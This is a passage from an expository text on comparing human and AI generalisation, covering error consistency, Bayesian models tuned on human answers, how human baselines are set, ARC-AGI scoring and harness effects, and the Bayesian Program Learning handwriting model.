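Most comparisons between people and models use percentage accuracy, but two learners can get the same score by making different errors. Suppose each answers ten queries in Lake and Baroni's miniature language and gets eight right. The first learner always keeps the outputs in the order of the words, so it misses the two queries with "kiki", the word that swaps its two sides. The second has learned every rule but drops the last circle of the two longest answers, neither of which involves "kiki". On ten new short queries that use "kiki", such as "dax kiki lug", the first learner would score 0% and the second 100%.

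### Agreement on individual items

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It starts from the share of items on which two learners are both right or both wrong, c_obs. Some agreement would occur by chance. If the learners have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

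which is 0.68 for two learners who each score 80%. Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The two learners above are both right on six queries and never both wrong, so c_obs is 0.6 and κ is −0.25. If they had missed the same two queries, κ would be 1.

Geirhos and colleagues compared how people and 16 image-recognition networks classified the same pictures into 16 categories. People tended to find the same pictures hard, and the networks agreed with one another even more closely. Between people and networks, however, κ was close to zero for line drawings and for images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Two learners that use the same method should make similar errors, so a κ near zero is evidence that their methods differ. A high κ doesn't show that their methods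 are the same, because two sorting programs can return identical lists by different procedures.

κ also has weaknesses, which Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) examined in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. It depends on how well the two accuracies match. If people score 80% and a model scores 95%, κ cannot exceed 0.35, even if every item the model misses is one that people miss too. If the model is always right, κ is zero whatever people do. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right about half the time, because κ then has a simple meaning. It is the share of answers that the model would have copied from people if it had made the rest independently. Even then, a model that scores 95% cannot exceed 0.10.

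They also found that estimates of κ are very noisy. Even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in one influential benchmark. When they recalculated published results, that gap remained, but many of the differences between vision models were not significant. A test of ten queries is far too short for this kind of analysis unless many people take it.

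### Difficulty, types of error and likelihood

Item-level correlation compares the share of people who give a particular answer to each item with the model's probability of giving that answer. It shows whether the same items are hard for people and the model, but not whether they are equally hard for both. If people get three items right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and a model gets them right 50%, 40% and 30% of the time, the correlation is 1.

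*CogGym* uses the square of this correlation, R², to compare 50 language models with people on 258 experiments about everyday reasoning. On text experiments, the best model's R² with people was 0.59, while the expected R² between two halves of the human participants was 0.93. *CogGym* also compares the full distributions of answers. Repeated runs of a model gave nearly the same answer, so the researchers asked each model to write out a distribution over the possible answers. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the best model's distance from people was 0.10, compared with 0.05 between halves of the human sample.

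Lake and Baroni sorted errors into types, which gives information that a correlation leaves out. But the researcher must define the types in advance, and Lake and Baroni's two types covered fewer than half of human errors. The log-likelihood of the human answers under a model uses every answer and doesn't require error types, but the total doesn't show where the model went wrong.

### A network tuned on human answers

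Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (August 2026) used all three kinds of evidence to test a method for predicting people's answers. It begins with a Bayesian model, which has a list of possible rules and a prior probability for each, meaning how plausible the rule is before any examples arrive. The model raises or lowers these probabilities according to how well each rule explains the examples. It then predicts an answer y by averaging over the rules h:

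P(y | examples) = Σ_h P(y | h) × P(h | examples).

The sum over possible rules is often too long to compute, so in the first stage the researchers train a transformer to approximate it. A program draws a rule at random from the prior, uses it to generate study examples and a query, and trains the network to predict the answer without being given the rule. The network predicts best when it gives each answer the probability it has across all the rules that could have produced the examples, which is the Bayesian prediction. In the second stage, the researchers train the same network on people's answers and keep the version that best predicts human answers left out of training.

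One test was the number game described earlier, in which people judge what else an unknown program would produce. The Bayesian model has 5,084 possible rules, some mathematical, such as "even numbers" or "multiples of 10", and the rest intervals, such as "20 to 30". As in the model of alien figures, a rule that allows fewer possibilities gains more from each example that fits it. "Multiples of 10" allows ten numbers and "even numbers" allows fifty, so the examples 60, 80, 10 and 30 favour "multiples of 10" by a factor of 625.

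The human data covered 255 sets of example numbers. The researchers tuned the network on 178 sets, checked it on 26 and tested it on the other 51, with a judgement for every number from 1 to 100. The table compares the full method with its parts. "Typical gap" is the root-mean-square difference between the model's probability of "yes" and the share of people who said "yes".

| Model | Number game: correlation with people | Number game: typical gap | Number game: log-likelihood | Instruction task: log-likelihood |
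|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 | −31,332.6 | – |
| Network, Bayesian stage only | 0.65 | 0.307 | −31,435.7 | −466.4 |
| Network, human answers only | 0.54 | 0.221 | −31,465.2 | −1,653.6 |
| Network, both stages | 0.81 | 0.153 | −28,157.9 | −343.6 |

The network with both stages is best on every measure, but the ranking of the other models depends on the measure. The Bayesian model correlates better with people than the network trained only on human answers does, but its probabilities are further from people's. It often gave too much probability to one rule. After 8, 80 and 48, it gave "multiples of 8" a probability of 0.89, while people also accepted other even numbers, numbers ending in 8 and everything in the eighties. Tuning reproduced people's acceptance of other even numbers and numbers ending in 8, but not of everything in the eighties.

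Much of the improvement came simply from fitting to human answers, which the researchers checked by tuning the Bayesian model to them too. Changing only the prior probabilities of its rules hardly helped (a correlation of 0.67). When they also let numbers belong to a rule to different degrees, the correlation rose to 0.78 and the log-likelihood to −28,736.7, about four fifths of the two-stage network's improvement. This kind of tuning is impractical for most Bayesian models because their lists of rules are much longer.

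A second test, on the logical concepts mentioned earlier, shows that accuracy alone can miss improvements in how well a model predicts people's answers. The network labelled 69% of objects correctly both before and after tuning on human answers, but tuning improved the log-likelihood of people's answers by 7,826 points.

### People's errors in the miniature language

For the instruction task, the researchers collected answers from 166 new people, who learned eight other miniature languages. They tuned the network on these answers, then used it to predict the answers that Lake and Baroni's participants had given in the original language. The typical probability that the network gave to each symbol of the human answers, calculated as before, was 0.71. It was 0.62 without human tuning and 0.19 without the Bayesian stage, not far above the 0.14 for random choice.

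Lake and Baroni's best network had a log-likelihood of −349.2, which is 5.6 points lower than the new network's and within the 8 points they required to call one model better. But they had written human-like errors into its training data by hand. The new network learned such errors from other people learning other languages, which is better evidence that the errors reflect general habits rather than something peculiar to one set of words and rules.

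The tuned model's errors still differ from people's. One-to-one translations, with a single circle for each word, made up 44.4% of its errors and 24.4% of people's. Among errors on instructions with "kiki", 7.0% of the model's kept the word order, compared with 23.3% of people's. Before tuning, the model's shares were 10.4% and 0%, so tuning raised both, but the first is now too high and the second still too low to match people.

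Across the tasks, tuning moved the network towards simpler rules than the Bayesian models favoured. In the number game, "even", "odd" and "ending in" a given digit gained influence. In the logical task, rules about single features gained influence, while rules with words such as "all" or "exists" lost it. The researchers found these shifts by describing the network's predictions as a mixture of the Bayesian model's rules, so they could have missed patterns that none of those rules describe.

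Lake and colleagues warn against reading the two stages as an account of childhood, in which children start out as Bayesian reasoners and then pick up bad habits. The tuning data record only how adults answer, so they can't show whether a habit came from language, schooling or the experiment's setup. The network without a Bayesian stage failed, but this doesn't show that people need built-in Bayesian knowledge, because that network had about 30 million weights and only 166 people's answers to learn from. To study development, they suggest starting from a plausible innate structure and training on video from cameras that children wear.

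A good fit to human answers also doesn't show what form people's knowledge takes. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) report that large language models fit human answers on a logical rule-learning task at least as well as Bayesian models that use explicit rules. They suggest that language models may embody a different theory of the basic concepts people use. Lake and colleagues reply that nobody controls what text such models are trained on, which makes their successes harder to interpret.

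### Language models in the number game

In December 2025, Bazigaran and Sohn used the same 255 sets of numbers for *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*. They gave each set to OpenAI's o1-mini, asked for a yes or no on every number from 1 to 100, and averaged the answers over ten runs. At least nine people had judged each item. The researchers compared the answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical answers to 1. The divergence from a standard Bayesian model was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini.

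Most of the gap arose with only one example. Given just the number 15, people also accepted nearby numbers and multiples of 5, while o1-mini accepted little except 15. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were. Bazigaran and Sohn also estimated how much prior weight each learner gave to mathematical rules rather than intervals. The best value was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, so the best-fitting model for o1-mini gave intervals no weight.

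To explain the one-example result, they changed the Bayesian model so that it ignored prior probabilities and used only the rule that made the examples most probable. This version fitted o1-mini best (0.42) and people worst (0.66), because it does not generalise beyond a single example. If that example is 15, the model chooses the interval that contains only 15, which gives that number a probability of 1, higher than any other rule can.

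GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B generalised even less systematically. All these models are now old, and the newer ones that accepted 41 after 15, 39 and 35 clearly generalised by rule. The comparison of averages is also uneven, because nine people have nine sets of habits, while ten runs of one model are more like asking the same person ten times. Accepting only 15 is not an error, because the program might produce nothing else and the task has no correct answer.

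### Choices behind a human baseline

Human scores depend on how people were tested, which many papers don't fully report. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, checked 101 reports that introduced tests of answering questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

They then measured how much such details matter by giving people 960 questions from ten of these tests under different conditions. When people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right. Thirteen of 20 models scored higher than people in the first condition, and six did in the second. On one test, people's scores differed by 24 points between the two conditions.

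Exclusions also change the human baseline. Lake and colleagues recruited 226 people for the eight miniature languages and excluded 60. Twenty missed two or more catch trials, in which the answer was on the screen, and another 28 did not get through the study phases. Missing a catch trial suggests inattention, but failing to learn the examples may reflect the ability the experiment is meant to measure. The baseline therefore describes people who can learn the examples, as in the fourteen-example experiment, where similar exclusions raised the human score.

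Pay may affect effort. These participants received $10 each, and those in another study received $15 an hour. Each study paid everyone on the same terms, so neither can show whether a bonus for correct answers would have raised scores.

What a task measures depends on whether people can look back at earlier examples or take notes. In the miniature languages and the logical task, earlier examples stayed on the screen, which makes people comparable to a network that receives all the examples as input. Lake and colleagues also modelled a task in which people sorted objects into two categories and had to remember earlier trials because these disappeared. The researchers excluded 11 people from the language experiment for using outside aids such as screenshots, pencil and paper or AI assistants. That rule keeps the human data uniform, but a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering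 has something like a pencil and paper.

A human score may be the average person's score, the score of the majority answer, or the best performer's score. Suppose that 20 equally able people each answer ten queries, with an independent 80% chance of getting each one right. Their average will be about 80%, and the majority answer will almost always be correct. There is also about a 90% chance that at least one person gets all ten right. A "best human" score is therefore partly luck unless the same person repeats it on new items. The choice of human score also matters for the puzzle benchmarks.

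### Competence and performance

A learner's failure may not reflect what it knows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the knowledge a system has, and performance, what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. They apparently know something about gravity that doesn't show in how they handle toys.

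Firestone suggests making comparisons between people and machines fairer by giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. In one study, researchers put a model of the human retina in front of image-recognition networks and then altered pictures until the networks misread them. The altered pictures also misled people who saw them briefly. In another experiment, people labelled meaningless patterns using only the labels available to a network, and they agreed with the network's odd choices more often than chance. Some differences remain after such adjustments. Nine convolutional networks that could tell whether one shape was inside another performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial.

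The distinction between knowing the rules and applying them correctly can excuse errors by models or people. Lake and Baroni's network almost never gives answers longer than eight circles, and a defender could say that it understands the rules but is limited in the length of its output. Most people would explain a human error on a six-circle answer in the same way. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* applies this reasoning to systematicity itself, and adds that a learner may fail to build a reusable part because it would rarely get to reuse it.

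Researchers often excuse errors as slips when people make them but not when networks do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of a bias called "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. If every human error counts as a slip and every network error as missing knowledge, no result could show that the two are alike.

An excuse for a failure is useful only if someone can test it. If memory causes people's errors on long instructions, letting them write down intermediate steps should remove most of those errors. If the limit on output explains a network's failure, the network should succeed when the answer is short. The network's failure on the chain of familiar rules that Willkomm and colleagues tested is hard to excuse, because the answer has only four circles and the network could carry out both steps separately.

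People's results need the same scrutiny. One test in *HumanVQA* asks about small details in large pictures. People got at most 60.6% right, although the test's designers had reported 98.95%. The published figure covers the whole test, while the new one covers a sample of 96 questions with two options each, but Kang and colleagues think that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen. A model that beat people on this test might have done so only because it had a clearer view of the pictures.

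### Predicting answers and getting them right

Human baselines serve two aims that researchers often conflate. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) call a system human-level if it is as accurate as people, and human-like if it shares their patterns of error, uncertainty and disagreement. A human-like system may be less accurate than people.

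In the miniature language, 19 of 22 people answered "zup kiki dax" correctly. A model built to answer correctly should give the right answer every time, whereas a model built to predict people should give it 86% of the time and make their mistakes the rest of the time. Always taking the second model's most probable answer would make it correct every time on this item, but this fails on any item that most people get wrong.

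The aims conflict less while models are weaker than people, because making fewer mistakes of kinds that people don't make helps with both. In the 11 *CogGym* experiments with reported accuracies, people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.73, which was not a significant difference. The model tended to predict people's responses better in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. The researchers take this as evidence that models' poor fit to people is not a side effect of outperforming them. However, they had chosen experiments on which people do nearly as well as possible, so the result provides little evidence about tasks on which models are far ahead.

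Benchmarks can also fail at both aims if their labels are doubtful. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks about matters such as irony, morality and social support. People agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time overall, but only 45% of the time on whether a remark was supportive, which is below the 50% expected by chance. For questions like these, they recommend comparing a model with the full range of human answers. They also recommend asking each person how sure they are, since a group split between two confident camps differs from one in which everyone is undecided. They accept that this standard makes little sense for proving theorems, where copying human mistakes would be a fault.

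## Large pretrained models on unfamiliar puzzles

When Lake and Baroni tried GPT-4 on their fourteen-example language task in 2023, it got at most 58% of the queries right, compared with 80.7% for people. That score is a poor guide to current models, because developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. Lake and Baroni also published the study examples and the grammar, so newer models may have been trained on them, and a fair repeat would need new rules as well as new words.

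ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that tests whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule from very little evidence, has a longer record. Its name comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and "artificial general intelligence", and the ARC Prize foundation now runs it. The best models have nearly perfect scores on all three versions.

### Coloured grids

In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply this rule to a new grid. In a made-up example, the rule moves every blue shape to the bottom edge and turns the largest shape red.

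The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019, along with a definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't rely on remembering the answer to another. The rules rely only on "core knowledge", basic ideas such as what an object is and how shapes can be turned or mirrored.

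The solver must produce the whole output grid, and only an exact match counts. Random guessing will almost never succeed, since even a three-by-three grid can be filled with ten colours in a billion ways. A solver that gets each cell right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, would complete a full-sized grid correctly only 41% of the time.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format of version 1, but its puzzles require several steps or several rules applied in sequence. People take about 30 seconds on average per version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds per version 2 puzzle. The foundation tested the version 2 puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and describes them as 100% solvable, meaning that people solved every puzzle, not that a typical person solves them all.

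Progress was slow at first. The winner of the first public contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the version 1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% on version 1 and 89.2% on version 2 in June 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on version 2, compared with 24% for the best contest entry a year earlier.

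Reasoning explains part of this rise, but the *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that practice probably explains some as well. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC-AGI format, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeated millions of times, this could cover most of the kinds of rule the test uses. The foundation found one sign that ARC-AGI data had entered training. Its prompt gives models the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or explaining which colour each number stands for. Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless described 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which is the mapping ARC-AGI uses.

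A private test set keeps models from memorising the answers, but it doesn't prevent this kind of practice. The networks that Mondorf and colleagues trained on thousands of grid puzzles were in a similar position, since each test puzzle was new but the kind of puzzle was familiar. The designers of ARC-AGI intended some familiarity, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the public training puzzles as a way for solvers to learn all the core knowledge they will need. It is unclear how far developers went beyond this.

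### Games without instructions

The foundation designed version 3, released in March 2026, to make such practice less useful. It consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, chooses from a handful of actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell, and watches what changes. The prompt says only that this is a game and that the player should win, so players must work out the goal as well as the rules.

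The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, such as green for "go". Each has at least six levels, and the first is so easy that random key presses sometimes complete it. Later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones, so the games test compositional generalisation, but players have to discover the components by experiment instead of from study examples.

Except for some opening levels, the designers accepted a level only if they estimated that random play would win it no more than once in 10,000 tries. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and share few rules with the public ones. The foundation uses half of these, called "semi-private", to test commercial models over the internet, and the other half are for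 contests.

### What the score measures

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, its score for the level is

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

With a baseline of 10 actions, a model that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and total 21, so a model that matches people on the first level but completes no others scores 1/21, or less than 5%. A low total can therefore result from completing few levels or from completing many with far more actions than people need.

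*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize obtained the baseline. ARC Prize invited 458 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where each person had one attempt at each game. At first, the second-best player on a level set its baseline. But in at least one level, players could rule out the shortest solution through an early choice they had no way to judge, so the baseline could depend on luck as well as skill. The foundation switched to the median player among those who completed the level. It also raised the maximum score for each level from 100% to 115%, so that a strong player could still reach 100% overall despite one weak level.

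Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 24, 40, 55 and 80 actions. The baseline would be 24 under the old rule and 40 under the new one, so the score of a model that takes 40 actions would rise from 36% to 100%. The foundation estimates that the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. However, a perfect score now requires a model to match the median of the people who finished, rather than nearly the best of about ten people.

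The foundation often states that people can solve 100% of the games. It counts a game as solvable if at least two people completed it, usually out of about ten. In the published records for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) completed every level. OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48% on these games. A model that scores 100% is therefore well ahead of a typical person.

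Counting actions also favours a player who thinks for a long time before moving. Models can reason at any length between actions, because only moves that affect the game count. People had about 20 minutes for each game and received $5 for each one they completed, with no reward for using fewer moves. These conditions may explain some of the human moves, and people might use fewer if their pay depended on the number.

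### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, scoring 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

The setups differ in what the model can remember. A harness is the program that passes each game screen to the model and returns the model's action. In the foundation's standard harness, the model keeps its visible notes but loses its private reasoning after each action. The harness also limits the game history to 175,000 characters and drops the oldest part when it grows too long. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history holds only about 42 screens. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's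 own settings, which for Astra preserve the reasoning between actions and summarise old material instead of deleting it.

OpenAI had pointed this out in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with preserved reasoning and summaries, while producing a sixth as much text in the second setup. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now reports results from both setups.

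The table gives percentage scores on the semi-private games. The later standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The foundation doesn't name the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% in its results list, but the list's figures for the other three models with two scores match their Provider Adapter results.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
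| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores come from different harnesses. Astra still scored much higher in either setup. Under the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With preserved reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones.

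The standard harness score suits comparisons between models, because the harness treats them all alike and tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. The adapter score seems more suitable for comparing models with people, because the people in San Francisco could remember why they had made their previous move. A person who lost that memory after every action and had to rely only on notes would presumably do worse too.

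With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected models to need more actions than people even after they could complete the games. It now thinks performance is closer to all or nothing, because a model that understands how a game works usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

### What the spring models misunderstood

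Before these gains, ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but didn't turn this into a rule for playing. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container and another applied the paint, but it never combined these observations. Similarly, the transformer that Willkomm and colleagues tested on a chain of rules could carry out each step but not the whole chain.

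Models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Pretraining hurt the models here because they wasted actions testing rules from other games.

Finally, a model could complete a level despite misunderstanding the rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, although it had wrongly inferred that clicking teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets. The foundation caps the score for a game at the weighted share of levels completed. This game has seven levels, so a model that completes only the first can score at most 3.6%, however few actions it takes. Opus scored 2.04%.

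Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick to it when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea without committing to it. A score alone would not have shown this difference.

This diagnosis warrants caution. The foundation used AI coding tools to find the failures and then checked the findings by hand. The scored runs did not show GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the analysis relied on separate runs that encouraged the model to explain itself. OpenAI later found that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion came from losing its reasoning after each action. Some of GPT-5.5's failure to commit to an idea may have had the same cause.

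### Astra's shorthand

Under the standard harness, a model relies mainly on its notes to recall its earlier thinking, and Astra wrote unusually compact ones. It recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two moving parts, so the plan is to lengthen part 8, pull back part 10 and then shorten part 8. Another note records a turn number, the player's coordinates, which way the player is facing and that the player is carrying nothing.

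The notes suggest that Astra broke a game into objects and operations that it could recombine, which the spring models had failed to do. The foundation saw similar but less precise notes from other models. But the foundation chose these examples for their clarity, and it did not test whether the shorthand caused the better play. A controlled test could compare a model's scores when it writes its notes in shorthand and when it writes them in ordinary sentences of the same length.

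### Few examples after vast pretraining

Each ARC-AGI puzzle gives the solver little evidence, but a large pretrained model also draws on an enormous amount of earlier text and practice. One way to estimate what this earlier training adds is to test a model without it. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from random weights for an hour and a half on one graphics card. Its only training data were about a thousand puzzles, including the study pairs of the test puzzles but not their answers. It scored 44% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on those of ARC-AGI-2.

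A network with no knowledge of language or the world can learn a good deal from the puzzles alone, but a large model does far better. The comparison can't show whether the large model's advantage comes from broad knowledge, reasoning, or practice on similar puzzles. It also covers only the grid puzzles, and there is no comparable score on version 3 for a network with so little experience.

In April, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued that models reason well only in fields where they have wide knowledge from training and can check their answers, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. The September scores are hard to reconcile with a strict version of this claim, because the games avoid language and cultural knowledge, and the private games have largely different rules from the public ones. Astra clearly worked out the rules of private games from very few actions, but the format had been public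 for months, and outsiders can't tell how many similar games its developer had generated for training.

The human testers also brought experience that nobody can count, since adults have handled objects for decades and many have probably played video games.

Systems that run offline give better evidence about leaks, because nobody has to send the contest puzzles to an outside company. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built on an open model with 176 billion weights. It tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then saves the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any useful scripts in files. Its weights are not trained on the test games. It scored 87.22% on version 2 and 75.56% on version 3 on the contests' public leaderboards. Faisal reports that the winners on the private contest sets scored 91.25% and 72.56%. But these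 systems are specialised. Frieder credits many design and training choices, some specific to these contests, so the scores also reflect what the designers knew about the puzzles.

Knowledge built into a harness doesn't always transfer to new games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one unseen game, but it stayed at 0% on another.

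Tools further complicate the comparison with people. In a setup where Astra could run its own code, it wrote a set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a path finder, then programs for combat and for predicting patrols. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no computer to program and no scratch pad, so the foundation treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter, where the foundation did not supply a sandbox for running code.

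Learning from few actions was also expensive. Astra's 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. If they complete 42% of attempts, as on the public games, each completed game costs about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost. The private games are harder, so the gap is probably smaller on those. Better memory raised the score from 62.7% to 99.9% and reduced the cost from $26,098 to $18,817.

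All the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player can rely on a confirmed rule for the rest of the game, and a short list of rules is enough to plan with. The rules of Lake and Baroni's miniature language are also fixed, so "fep" means "three times" throughout the test. The foundation acknowledges that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Faisal describes the fourth version, planned for early 2027, as a test of whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

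## Whether explicit representations of structure improve generalisation

GPT-6 Astra listed objects and operations in its notes for the ARC-AGI-3 games, although the test did not include such a list. Hofer and colleagues' whistle model started with an inventory of parts and reproduced unfamiliar whistles better than a network without one.

Designers can put structure in several places. They can make parts and rules the hidden variables that a model must infer, as the whistle model does with its codes. They can build structure into a network's architecture, so that some operations are easy and others are impossible. They can annotate the training data, for example with the grammatical tree of each sentence. They can also leave the network unchanged and surround it with programs and notes that divide up the task.

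A structured model often has information that the model it is compared with lacks, such as the whistle model's prepared primitives. A higher score can then come from the structure, the extra information or both, so it matters whether both models had the same data and training.

### How Bayesian Program Learning draws a character

BPL, the model that came close to human accuracy on Omniglot in 2015, treats each character as a small program for moving a pen. Lake and colleagues define a stroke as everything between pressing the pen down and lifting it, and a sub-stroke as a movement between brief pauses. They cut the recordings of the background characters into about 55,000 sub-strokes and grouped these by shape and size into 1,250 primitives. BPL invents a new character in four steps:

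1. It chooses the number of strokes, according to how often each number occurs in the background characters.
2. For each stroke, it chooses the number of sub-strokes and a primitive for each one. Each choice depends on the previous primitive, which makes common sequences such as right angles more likely.
3. It gives each sub-stroke an exact shape and size, close to what is typical for its primitive.
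4. It chooses a relation for each stroke. A stroke can begin at a position of its own, at the start or end of an earlier stroke, or somewhere along an earlier stroke.

A capital T, for instance, could be a horizontal stroke and a vertical one that begins halfway along it. If k is the number of strokes, Sᵢ a stroke and Rᵢ its relation to the earlier strokes, the probability of a character is

P(character) = P(k) × P(S₁) P(R₁) × P(S₂) P(R₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₖ) P(Rₖ | S₁, …, Sₖ₋₁).

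Each run of the program produces one drawing of the character. It slightly changes the shapes, sizes and attachment points, shifts and rescales the whole drawing, and then lays down ink. Two runs therefore draw the same character differently, much as two people would.

To recognise a character, BPL has to work backwards from the ink to the program, and there are far too many programs to try. The search thins the ink to lines one pixel wide and marks where the lines end or fork. Guided random walks along these lines then propose ways of drawing the character, and the search scores the proposals and refines the best. In the 2013 forerunner of BPL, Lake and colleagues kept the five best programs for each image.

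To compare a known character with a test image, the model adjusts each program's drawing to fit the new image and calculates how probable the image is. It also does the reverse, starting from programs for the test image. The two directions would agree if the search were exact, but it is approximate, so using both worked better in pilot tests.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

BPL's lead over neural networks is weak evidence that representing characters as strokes helps, because BPL had pen recordings that the networks lacked. Lake and colleagues also tested damaged versions of BPL, called lesions, which started from the same recordings.

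One lesion replaced the separate strokes with a single long curve. The researchers trained this version on the same drawings, with the strokes joined by straight lines. Another kept the strokes but removed what BPL had learned about which shapes, sizes and positions are common, and no longer let strokes attach to one another. The last tripled the normal variation between drawings of one character.

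The table combines results from the main paper by Lake and colleagues and its supplement. The last three columns come from visual Turing tests, in which 50% is the best result for the model.

| Version of BPL | Classification errors (%) | Judges right: new examples of a character (%) | Judges right: new characters for an alphabet (%) | Judges right: new characters of any kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
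| Complete | 3.3 | 52 | 49 | 57 |
| No learned preferences about parts | 3.5 | 54 | 69 | 64 |
| Too much variation between drawings | 11.0 | 80 | – | – |
| One long curve | 14.0 | 65 | – | 68 |

Replacing the strokes with one curve raised classification errors from about 13 to 56 in 400 trials. This is the clearest evidence that dividing a character into strokes helps, although a single complicated curve may also be harder to fit to an image. The version that allowed too much variation provides little evidence about structure because it kept all its parts.

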